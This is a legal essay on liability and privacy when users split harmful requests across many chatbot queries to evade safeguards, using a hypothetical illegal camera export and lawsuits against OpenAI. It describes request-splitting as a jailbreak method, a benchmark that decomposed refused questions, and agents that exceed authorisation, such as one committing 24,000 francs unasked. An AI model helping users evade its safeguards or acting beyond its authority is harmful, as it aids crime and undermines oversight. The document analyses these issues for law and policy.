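The government can obtain bank records relatively easily. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment right to privacy in records held by their banks, so investigators did not need a warrant. Courts have given more protection to private messages. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the government needs a warrant to force an email provider to hand over the contents of a customer's messages. Chatbot conversations reveal about as much as emails do, although one of the parties is the company's own software.

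A warrant requires probable cause and must specify what investigators may search. Splitting a plan across many requests makes both requirements harder to meet, because each request may look innocent on its own and investigators may not know which accounts are involved. The Supreme Court lets judges consider innocent-looking acts together when deciding whether probable cause exists. Investigators can therefore rely on a pattern, but they have to explain it before they have seen most of the evidence.

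The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also limits what companies that carry messages or store and process data for the public can disclose. Investigators generally use a warrant for content, but they can get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena. They can therefore find out who owns two accounts more easily than what the owner asked. The Act lets companies disclose content voluntarily in some situations, including when they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. That exception would fit the Florida case, but it would rarely cover a slow-moving fraud.

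How the Act applies to chatbots is uncertain. Congress wrote it for email and remote data processing. Its protection for processing services depends partly on whether the provider is allowed to use the content for other purposes, so a provider that trains models on conversations may fall outside that protection.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a provider can usually search its own systems for its own reasons. The Tenth Circuit considered the limits of this in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). AOL's automatic filter matched one of four images attached to an email to a known image of child sexual abuse. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. The court held that the Center was a governmental entity, or at least acted as the government's agent. The analyst had also searched further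 than AOL, whose staff had not opened the email. Ackerman's conviction still survived a later appeal because the Center had acted in good faith.

The same problem could arise if a monitor flags a series of AI conversations and the provider sends them all to the police before any employee has read them. An officer who opens them may be conducting a new search. Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has matched to a known illegal image. The argument for a warrant is stronger with AI conversations, because a monitor may well flag them by mistake, while an image match is almost certain to be right.

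If a law required providers to search, courts could treat those searches as government searches. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways this way, including some that federal rules authorised but did not require, because the government had strongly encouraged them. Congress requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but expressly does not require them to look for it. A duty to monitor AI users for split requests would therefore need careful drafting, or courts might exclude the evidence it produced.

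### European limits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the provider's monitoring as well as the government's access. A provider needs a legal basis for analysing personal data, such as a legitimate interest in preventing misuse, and may not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Keeping every conversation indefinitely because some might later reveal a plan would be hard to justify.

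The regulation also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A misuse score that led almost automatically to a ban might raise the same issue, although some account closures would not affect the user seriously enough for the rule to apply. Where it does apply, the decision is allowed only under a recognised exception, and the user usually has the right to ask for human review and contest the result.

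### Suspicion and the burden of proof

Critics object that pattern-based suspicion reverses the burden of proof. Someone who has made 40 individually permitted requests has to explain why they don't add up to a crime, and may not know which ones raised the suspicion. Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026), in *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders*, argue that this is a growing problem in financial surveillance. Traditionally, a person could in principle challenge a suspicion by tracing it to someone's judgement about a particular transaction. AI systems instead produce suspicion continuously from many pieces of data, and it is even harder to contest because bank reports are confidential.

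The prosecution still bears the burden of proof at a criminal trial, and judges enforced it in *Taylor*. But a strong pattern puts practical pressure on a defendant to explain it. Rinderknecht chose to testify, which apparently helped to convict him. People have less protection outside a courtroom. The IRS took shopkeepers' money and usually heard their explanations afterwards.

The best reply is that a pattern should be enough to open an inquiry but not to decide it. Pavlidis and colleagues describe suspicion as a threshold below proof at which authorities may intervene. A provider could respond to an ambiguous pattern by preserving the relevant records, having a person read them and, if there is no immediate danger, asking the user for an explanation. These steps intrude on privacy, but they are much easier to reverse than a prosecution.

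That reply works only if the provider also holds off on consequences until the inquiry ends. A business that loses access to its AI tools for three weeks during an investigation has been penalized, even if the provider calls the suspension temporary and later restores the account.

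## When the user should be liable

Complete logs can prove who asked for what, but a court also needs a rule for deciding which users are guilty. That rule could be the existing criminal law, a new offence modelled on structuring, or that offence with a wilfulness requirement. The three give different results in an invented case similar to the one Anthropic reported about a procurement manager in Moscow.

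A US trading firm has a foreign customer who wants thermal cameras. Exporting them to the customer's country requires a licence, which the government would refuse. Over six weeks, someone at the firm asks a chatbot for:

- a list of camera suppliers (week 1);
- a summary of the customer's tender (week 2);
- letters to a freight company, naming a buyer in a third country (week 4);
- a notice changing the recipient, once the cameras have left the United States (week 6).

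An honest trading firm might make any of these requests. Even the last is ordinary, because goods do change hands in transit. Four people could be typing:

- The manager planned the illegal export and makes all the requests.
- The first clerk writes only the letters and the notice, and believes that the original buyer has resold the cameras.
- The second clerk does the same work. He suspects that something is wrong and deliberately doesn't ask.
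- A researcher who studies sanctions evasion makes all four requests about an imaginary shipment.

### What existing law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the export rules. The violations in BIS's *Part 764* include prohibited exports, attempts, conspiracies, false statements about an export and any action taken "with intent to evade" the rules. Criminal punishment, up to 20 years in prison, requires wilfulness. *ITAR Criminal Violations*, a note by the law firm ArentFox, describes a district court that required defendants to know their conduct was unlawful, but not that a licensing requirement existed. The manager knows both, so she is guilty once the cameras are exported.

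She may be guilty of attempt or conspiracy earlier. An attempt generally requires an intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Asking for a list of suppliers in week 1 is probably mere preparation, while giving the freight company a false buyer in week 4 is probably enough. Conspiracy can apply sooner, because the law punishes the agreement itself. If the manager and the customer agreed on the plan in week 1, the general federal conspiracy statute requires only one further act to advance the plan, and looking up suppliers would be enough. She cannot conspire with a chatbot or with a clerk who knows nothing of the plan.

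She also can't escape liability by having the first clerk do the incriminating parts. The second branch of the accomplice statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), covers people who act through an innocent agent. In *McGee*, a Tenth Circuit case on FindLaw, a man had a woman carry the drug PCP without her knowing what it was. The court rejected his argument that his conviction could not stand because she had no criminal intent. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Ruffin* (1979) involved a statute that applied only to people connected with certain federally funded agencies. The court held that an outsider could still be guilty if he caused an innocent insider to do the prohibited act.

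Under § 2(b), the acts of the defendant and the intermediary count together towards the completed offence, according to the Congressional Research Service. The defendant must have the intent that the underlying crime requires. The section is therefore a kind of aggregation rule that adds up what several people did and judges the total by the organiser's intent. It could cover an AI agent that sends the letters itself, since a note to the 1948 version refers to an "innocent agent or instrumentality".

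The first clerk is innocent because she doesn't know she is helping to commit a crime. Entire organisations can consist largely of people in her position. Anthropic compares some of its biology cases with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive work, and some learned the programme's real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. Asking users in this position to explain their requests may not help, because their answers would be honest but wrong.

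The second clerk is harder to judge. BIS publishes a list of "red flags" for exporters, such as a freight company appearing as the final destination. Exporters may normally rely on what a customer tells them, but they must inquire once a red flag appears. BIS also warns them not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. Under the export rules, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, according to the definition quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog.

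If the second clerk thought an illegal diversion very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it, he could be liable for a civil penalty. He could also be prosecuted, but it would be hard to prove that someone who never learned the plan acted wilfully. If he only found the paperwork odd, he was careless but not wilfully blind. BIS wants staff to take such concerns to senior officials, but that would not help much if the clerk's senior official is the manager.

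The researcher exports nothing and doesn't intend anyone else to, so she has committed no export offence.

### A new offence of splitting requests

Congress could copy the structuring statute and make it a crime to split requests to an AI model in order to evade the provider's safeguards. As with structuring, a failed attempt would still be a crime, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the user wanted the answers for anything illegal.

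The manager's guilt would then depend on why she divided the work. If she described the whole plan in one message, met a refusal and then asked for the pieces separately, her purpose was to evade the safeguards. But trading work naturally arrives in pieces. If she asked for suppliers in week 1 and letters in week 4 because that was when she needed them, she meant to evade export law but may never have thought about the chatbot's safeguards. The Moscow manager may also have divided the work without meaning to evade the safeguards. That user hid their location from Anthropic with a VPN but had Claude write the incriminating briefings on the same account.

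A chatbot could easily mistake the researcher's imaginary shipment for a real one and refuse to help, so she might also split her questions. The table assumes that the cameras reached the customer in every case except hers, and that the court knows what each person was thinking.

| User | Existing export offence | Splitting offence | Splitting offence with wilfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who split the work after a refusal | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty only if she knew that splitting was illegal |
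| Manager whose work came in pieces anyway | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Clerk who knew one part | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Clerk who suspected and did not ask | Possibly guilty, if wilfully blind | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Researcher who split her questions after a refusal | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty only if she knew that splitting was illegal |

The second clerk is not guilty of the new offence because he did not divide the work or aim to get it past the chatbot. Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but not for that purpose.

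Under the new offence, a court would convict the harmless researcher and acquit one of the two guilty managers. Adding the wilfulness requirement from *Ratzlaf* doesn't solve this, because it protects people who don't know the law, whether or not they are harmless. A specialist in sanctions evasion is more likely to have heard of the offence than a camera trader is.

A better way to protect the researcher is to require proof that the user intended to commit or assist a crime with the answers. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes "intent-based offences for knowingly bypassing AI guardrails". The researcher would still be guilty of such an offence if it required only an intent to get past the guardrails. If it required an intent to cause the underlying harm, she would not be guilty, but the offence would add little to existing law, under which the manager is probably guilty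 of an attempt by week 4 and perhaps of conspiracy by week 1.

### Which requests count together

Any splitting offence needs a way to identify the whole that the user divided. The tests from tax law are an obvious starting point, but some work better than others for AI misuse.

The binding commitment test would combine the requests only if the manager was already legally obligated to finish the plan when she made the first request. Courts generally refuse to enforce agreements to commit crimes, so no illegal plan would meet the test, however firm the agreement.

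The mutual interdependence test connects the shipping letters to the change of recipient, because there must be a shipment before anyone can redirect it. The test's link to the supplier list is weaker, since a trading firm could use that list for other customers. The test would also combine the steps of a legal export, which depend on each other in the same way, so interdependence is evidence that requests belong to one project but not that the project is illegal.

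The end result test fits best, because it combines the steps that the manager intended from the outset to lead to the illegal delivery. If she had planned an honest sale and thought of the diversion only in week 5, the test would not include the earlier requests. The answer also depends on whose intent the court examines, because the manager writes the letters as part of an illegal plan, while the first clerk writes the same letters as an isolated task.

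However, a prosecutor who has proved that the manager intended an illegal export from week 1 has already proved most of an attempt or conspiracy, so an aggregation rule adds little. When a court combines the researcher's questions under this test, they lead to a published article.

### The case for acting earlier

A new offence would be most useful against someone working alone, who has nobody to conspire with and may spend weeks on preparation that does not yet amount to an attempt. AI agents can also shorten the time between a serious step and the harm. Anthropic describes a hacker who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If that hacker had spent the previous month splitting the preparation into harmless-looking requests, a splitting offence would have applied throughout that month. Police could have sought a search warrant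 on that basis, as officers in Indiana and Tennessee once did over excessive purchases of cold medicine.

This argument assumes that someone notices the pattern during that month. A provider that notices it can already refuse further requests or close the account, without waiting for a new crime. Nobody could have arranged a prosecution in the three hours that mattered.

Legislators have also made liability begin earlier for some of the worst harms. US law already punishes anyone who develops a biological weapon, or attempts to, even if they never use it. The remaining gap is lone users whose criminal aim can be proved but whose preparation breaks no existing law. One example might be someone who has collected a plan for breaking into a hospital's network but has not yet touched the network.

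### The case against a general offence

AI requests have no published threshold, which makes deliberate splitting harder to prove and would also leave users unsure what they were forbidden to evade. Providers change their limits without notice, and one company's model may answer a request that another's refuses. Publishing exact limits would be fairer to users but would also help people stay just inside them. A legislature could limit the offence to users who had received a clear refusal that explained the danger. This would give fair notice but miss anyone careful enough to split the work from the start.

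The rule would also let private companies decide much of what counts as a crime, since a provider could extend the offence by changing its safeguards or terms of service. US courts have resisted this when applying the federal hacking statute. In *United States v. Drew* (2009), a judge threw out a conviction based on breaking a social network's terms, partly because such terms gave users too little notice of what was criminal. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court held that the search did not violate the statute, and warned that making every breach of a computer-use policy a crime would turn millions of ordinary people into criminals.

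Supporters could reply that a splitting offence requires a purpose to evade, which excludes people who merely ignore the terms. But it doesn't exclude the researcher, who also has that purpose. A stronger reply is that Congress could list the harms itself, making it an offence to evade a safeguard against illegal weapons exports but not a company's ban on crude jokes.

Freedom of speech is a further obstacle. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court recognised a right to receive information and ideas. Words that form part of a crime have much less protection, so the manager could not defend her false shipping letters as free expression. But questions from the researcher, a journalist or a curious citizen are not part of a crime. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that a federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was not prepared, at an early stage, to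 treat a chatbot's output as speech. The user's side of the conversation is plainly human expression, though, and a law that made people afraid to rephrase a question would discourage a lot of legitimate inquiry.

Security research may be the hardest activity to protect, because testing whether a safeguard can recognise split requests requires trying to evade it. The work behind the 2025 benchmark broke refused questions into smaller ones that guarded models answered, which would be hard to distinguish from misuse by the wording of the offence alone. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the hacking statute. A similar policy would help here, but a statutory exemption would be safer.

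An offence that covered only listed serious harms, required proof of criminal intent and exempted testing would avoid most of these objections. It would also be close to an ordinary law against preparing those crimes. Congress could write such a law without mentioning AI safeguards, and prosecutors could use deliberate splitting as evidence of intent. Both managers would be liable under it and the researcher would not, so it is preferable to a general ban on splitting requests.

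### When the system plans the steps

So far a person has written each request. Suppose the manager tells an AI agent to get the cameras to the customer by the end of June, and the agent itself invents the false buyer and decides to change the recipient. If she wanted an illegal delivery, her legal position is much the same as before. If she assumed that the agent would get a licence, she lacks the intent for the export crime, and the agent has no mind in which a court could find that intent.

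Mukherjee and Chang illustrate this gap with a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others, which copy large amounts of protected material. The request was lawful and general, so it is poor evidence that the user meant to copy anything. They propose that courts examine three features of the system:

- the goals it pursued, as a substitute for intent;
- the risks it predicted, as a substitute for foresight;
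- its safeguards, as a substitute for a standard of care.

A court would then divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users by mapping the links between the system and the people around it. A user who exploited a system known to take illegal shortcuts could be negligent or wilfully blind. If a user deliberately got around sound safeguards, the developer might not be liable, unless it should have foreseen that kind of misuse.

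This would help a civil court more than a criminal one. The agent's goals are evidence of how its developer built it, but not of what the manager wanted. Her exchanges with the agent would be better evidence of that. If it reported that the cameras needed a licence and she told it to carry on without one, she knew enough to be criminally liable. If it hid the licence requirement from her, she may have done nothing criminal.

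In an earlier article, Mukherjee and Chang go further. Where nobody can separate the human contribution from the machine's, they would treat the two as equivalent and, in some sectors, replace the search for a cause with strict liability or no-fault compensation. Accident victims could then be compensated without anyone deciding who chose each step. This approach is less useful for an illegal export, which may have no identifiable victim to compensate, and it can't justify sending the manager to prison.

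Scholars also disagree about careless users. Krook would impose strict liability on users for risks that are common knowledge, and would extend it to "taskers", people whom AI agents hire for physical jobs. The website RentAHuman already advertises such jobs, including one to bring an agent's user a cold Pepsi at a Barcelona club. A tasker who delivers a parcel of cameras may know as little as the first clerk, so strict liability could punish an innocent person unless courts interpreted "common knowledge" narrowly.

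In *Whodunit?*, Pearson, a law student, argues for nearly the opposite, that end users should be protected from liability for negligence but remain responsible for intentional or reckless misuse. Pearson aims to keep people from fearing a technology they don't understand and to give companies a reason to filter out careless uses. This protection is reasonable for a member of the public whose agent unexpectedly breaks a rule. It suits the trading firm less well, because professional exporters already have a duty to investigate red flags, and handing the paperwork to an AI agent shouldn't release them from it.

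## What the provider should have to notice and do

The trading firm's AI provider also contributed to the illegal export, because its model drafted the paperwork. Suppose the manager made all four requests on one account, and the notice in week 6 redirected the cameras to the customer whose tender the model had summarised in week 2. The notice alone would look like an ordinary change of plan, but someone who also had the tender would see that the new recipient had probably been the customer from the start. The two requests are about four weeks apart, so a provider that kept logs for 30 days would probably still have both, though it would have lost the tender if the manager had waited another week.

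Whether the provider has to make this comparison at all depends on the legal standard.

| Standard | When the provider would meet it | Effect on a provider deciding whether to look |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing and substantial help | It knew about the illegal export and its help amounted to taking part | Discourages looking, because ignorance is a complete answer |
| Wilful blindness | It thought the export was very probably illegal and deliberately avoided finding out | Penalises looking away from a suspicion, but not failing to form one |
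| Collective knowledge | Its employees had between them seen the tender, the letters and the notice | Encourages staff to compare notes, but also encourages the provider to show them less |
| Reason to suspect | The facts it had should have made it suspicious | Encourages it to review its records, but also to keep fewer |
| Negligence | A reasonable provider would have done more, and the failure caused harm | Encourages looking where that is worth the cost, but gives claimants evidence |
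| Strict liability | Its model's answers helped to cause the harm | Encourages looking if that prevents enough harm to pay for itself |

### When the provider knows

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew the group recruited on their platforms and had done too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies because they had treated the group like any other user and had no close connection to this attack. The justices weighed a defendant's knowledge together with the help it gave, so a remote helper is liable only if there is strong evidence that it consciously took part.

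The AI provider's help was more direct than Twitter's, since the manager used the model's letters to carry out the export. But if no employee read the letters, it is hard to argue that the provider knew what they were for. A prosecutor might reply that the model itself processed all four requests. Courts treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, but a model isn't an employee, and it may have processed the requests without detecting the plan.

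*Taamneh* left room for liability when a supplier sells unusually dangerous goods. The justices cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order drug company sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. He was licensed to buy it, so the quantity over time was important evidence that the company knew he was supplying the illegal trade. The 1943 Court contrasted morphine with sugar, which suppliers in an earlier case had sold to illegal distillers without joining their conspiracy. Shipping letters are more like sugar, while detailed help with altering a dangerous virus is more like morphine. A provider that kept giving such help to one account after a warning would be in a much weaker legal position.

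The *Cox* ruling is narrower still. Over about two years, a company working for Sony sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of suspected copyright infringement by its subscribers, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). A jury awarded $1 billion, but the Supreme Court reversed because knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it is not enough by itself to make a provider liable, as IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict* (2026) reports. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, although IPWatchdog calls the decision 7–2. Seven joined the majority opinion, and Justice Jackson joined Justice Sotomayor's separate one, according to Schmitz (2026), in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al*.

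A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, and nobody tailored it to illegal exports. If courts applied *Cox* outside copyright, a provider might not be liable in a civil case even if it learned about the manager's plan and kept answering her. That would be hard to defend, because Cox carried its subscribers' data, whereas an AI model writes a new answer for each request. Every letter it drafts after the provider learns about the plan is further help with the crime.

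Export law may already cover that situation. The regulations forbid anyone to forward, finance or "otherwise service" goods if they know an export violation is about to occur. It is debatable whether drafting a letter counts as servicing the cameras.

### When the provider avoids knowing

*Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) limits how far a company can protect itself through ignorance. A Hong Kong manufacturer copied a French company's deep fryer from a model sold abroad, which had no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without mentioning that it had copied the design. The Supreme Court treated this conduct as equivalent to knowledge, but rejected the lower court's looser test of deliberate indifference to a known risk.

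Zero data retention doesn't normally amount to wilful blindness. A provider that offers it to hospitals and banks for privacy reasons has formed no belief about the trading firm, so it isn't avoiding confirmation of anything. It would be wilful blindness if a reviewer had concluded that the manager was probably diverting the cameras, and an executive then moved her account to zero retention so that nobody would see more.

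The Second Circuit made a similar distinction in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a trademark case about counterfeit jewellery. General awareness of counterfeits on the site did not make eBay liable, but the court warned that a company that suspects particular sales may not deliberately avoid learning about them.

Wilful blindness therefore works well against a provider that stops an investigation, but a provider that never examined any account's history is safe.

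### When the facts are divided among staff

Suppose one reviewer checks the tender in week 2, sees nothing illegal and closes the file. In week 6, another reviewer checks the notice without knowing about the tender. Under the instruction in *Bank of New England*, a jury could treat the provider as knowing about both the tender and the notice. The jury would still need separate evidence that the provider acted wilfully.

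Other courts have been more cautious. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected a collective-knowledge instruction in a case about false claims for government money. The judges worried that a jury could find a company had acted knowingly even though none of its employees knew a claim was false.

Both courts have a point. Neither reviewer decided to help with an illegal export, so collective knowledge is a better test of whether the provider should have investigated than of whether it deserves criminal punishment.

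### When the provider should have suspected

The bank standard, reason to suspect, would cover the two reviewers without any finding about their intentions. But an AI reviewer would need broader knowledge than a bank clerk, who needs little training to recognise a run of deposits just under $10,000. The reviewer would have to know that thermal cameras may need an export licence, and the next file might be about viruses or network security. The law would therefore have to specify whose suspicion counts. The tender and the notice would probably be enough to make an export specialist suspicious, but they might not be enough for an ordinary reviewer.

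It would also have to specify which records count as the provider's. Under the arrangement Anthropic introduced in November 2026, the customer holds the records and its own security staff receive the alerts. At a small trading firm, the manager could be the one who receives the alerts. The provider would have no reason to suspect her, because the arrangement prevents it from seeing the relevant facts.

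A duty based only on the facts a provider has would encourage it to adopt arrangements that leave it with fewer records, or to delete its logs sooner. Banks can't do this because the law requires them to keep records. An AI version of the law would need to set a minimum retention period, at least for the most dangerous subjects, or place a duty on whoever holds the records.

The consequence of failing this standard should also be modest. The standard makes sense as a trigger for a closer look or a report, but the four requests are too ambiguous to justify holding the provider liable for the whole export.

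### The case for negligence

Negligence covers a provider's decision not to look for misuse, which the standards based on knowledge leave out. The claimant has to show that the provider owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable provider and caused the harm. Judge Learned Hand suggested a well-known test of reasonableness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, a precaution is necessary if it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

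In the earlier worked example, about 2,500 hours of reviewing a monitor's alarms identified 81 malicious accounts and wrongly flagged about 100 innocent ones. If an hour of review costs $100, the reviews cost $250,000, or about $3,100 for each malicious account found. If each innocent user also loses $2,000 through a mistaken suspension, the cost rises to about $5,600. Ignoring the cost of running the monitor, the provider should do the reviews if stopping a malicious account prevents more than $5,600 of harm on average. That is likely if the accounts are used to attack hospitals, but less clear if they are used to sell a few fake concert tickets.

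In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for AI developers' liability, though most legal scholars writing on the subject have preferred other rules. He argues that negligence suits general-purpose models because it is flexible and takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model saves honest exporters $10 million a year and earns its provider $1 million, but misuse causes $2 million of harm. Strict liability could lead the provider to withdraw the service, although it does much more good than harm. Under negligence, the provider could keep offering the service if it took reasonable care.

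Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law in two ways. Developers would owe a wider duty of care, covering economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. A claimant in such a case could also reach a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. Product liability law already has a similar rule for malfunctions. A claimant might benefit from Ramakrishnan's proposed rule if an AI agent invented the false buyer on its own initiative. The model's behaviour would look much less like a crime if the manager supplied the name and the model only typed it into a letter.

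Ramakrishnan himself objects that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because what they find may be used against them. He therefore considers liability inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, and calls for regulation in which government bodies or neutral experts check that developers investigate properly. Existing evidence law only slightly reduces the disincentive to investigate. Claimants in federal court generally can't use safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, but that rule doesn't protect a worrying review written before the injury.

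Claimants also face the general rule that people have no duty to control what others do, though there are exceptions for some relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chatbot provider might learn just as much about a dangerous user, but it has no clinical training and may have hundreds of millions of users.

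Another weakness is that the camera export may injure nobody in particular. Harms of that kind need a regulator because there may be no one who can sue the provider, however careless it was.

Strict liability would avoid arguments about what was reasonable, but it would make a provider pay even if the manager had split her work so well that no monitor could have found the plan. Paying for undetectable misuse gives the provider no reason to improve its monitoring, although the provider might respond by offering fewer services or buying insurance.

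### Yao's interaction-based framework

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, starts from the log of what passed between the user and the system. The aim is to find the point at which events departed from what the user had authorised. The framework has three categories:

- **Pure tool use:** the user controls each step, so ordinary law on defective products and warnings applies.
- **Collaborative planning:** the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, or the agent proposes a plan and the user carries it out. Yao compares these cases to those involving independent contractors and professional advisers.
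- **Autonomous drift:** the agent changes its aims or takes steps without checking with the user. Yao compares this to an employee who leaves the job to do something else, and also applies strict product liability.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to seek access to the event, but not to make a large payment. Yao would classify each stage of an interaction separately, so one incident can fall into more than one category.

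Yao's framework adds little when the manager requests each document, because she is using the model as a tool. Yao designed it for harm that the user did not fully choose, whereas a person who deliberately splits a plan has chosen all of it. The framework is more useful if she asks an agent to deliver the cameras and the agent invents the false buyer. The log could then show whether she approved the name, ignored a warning or knew nothing about it. Yao notes that California's AB 316 already prevents a company from using the system's autonomy alone as a defence.

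The framework depends heavily on the log, so Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard includes keeping logs that investigators can use, along with checking the user's constraints. Requiring logs would stop a provider from benefiting from missing records, but it conflicts with zero retention. A log can also be misleading if the user planned the crime elsewhere and told the agent a false story.

### What claimants allege

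OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm and wrongful-death lawsuits by early September 2026 (Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). A lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University comes closest to claiming a duty to consider requests together. The widow of one of the two people killed alleges that the accused gunman's conversations "cumulatively" revealed a plan and that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" (quoted in Futurism's *Warning Signs*).

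Her claims include negligence, strict product liability and negligent entrustment (giving something dangerous to a person unfit to have it), according to News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026). She also alleges that ChatGPT did not flag the exchanges for human review. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible. It has raised a free-speech defence, which she has contested, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

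Prosecutors consider only a small fraction of the accused man's messages usable at trial, so a reviewer sampling them at random could easily have missed the important ones. But according to *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting* (Martin, 2026), prosecutors believe that ChatGPT advised him on where and when he would find the most potential victims. If so, some exchanges may have been alarming by themselves, and a court might never have to decide whether OpenAI should have connected exchanges that were individually harmless.

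OpenAI had noticed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations before her attack. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed two relatives at home in British Columbia, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself. OpenAI has acknowledged that it had earlier banned her account because of what she wrote to ChatGPT, and she got around the ban by opening a second account, according to Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. OpenAI first flagged her conversations in June 2025, about eight months before the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a secondary account based on the Guardian's reporting.

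The province sued in San Francisco on 21 September. It alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny notes that this claim relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. No court has tested it. The messages have never become public, and Weichel reports that OpenAI refused to give them to the province. Without the messages, outsiders can't judge how specific the danger looked in June 2025.

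Witnesses to the shooting filed 30 lawsuits in early September, in addition to seven from victims' families (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier said OpenAI had caused the new cases by walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

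The case illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry about evidence. OpenAI's review is central to the claim against it, and a provider that had never looked at the account would be easier to defend. The review was still worth doing, because it led to a ban and gave the company a chance to warn someone. A good rule would let a court examine what OpenAI did after the review without leaving the company worse off for having looked.

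In *Gates v. OpenAI*, a North Carolina man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. He alleges that she first asked it about work and the household, then about her marriage, and then about a poisonous plant, saying she feared he might poison her. The suit has nine causes of action, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). Press reports date it to 5 November 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, had already listed it among cases filed on 14 October. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that prosecutors charged the wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April for lack of evidence. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police.

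A history of those questions would give a provider more reason for concern than any one of them. But the alleged explanation, self-protection, could be true of another user who asked the same things. A reviewer would have to consider that the user might be the one in danger, and a mistaken report could make her situation worse.

### Florida and other states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and did too little about risks to minors. A federal judge later returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In late September the state asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Eight more states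 sued in October, mainly over safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, these states also object to the way OpenAI collects children's data. A provider that stores more conversations to address the safety complaint may therefore make the privacy complaint worse.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also been conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI since April. In the announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), he said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges. The comparison leaves out the hardest part of a case against the company, proving what any person at OpenAI knew or intended.

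On 8 September, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems participate in crimes. The proposal could cover any business that owns, controls or distributes the system, but his office did not specify what the company would have to know or intend, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the penalties could include suspending a company's activity in Florida and that legislators are unlikely to consider the plan before March 2027.

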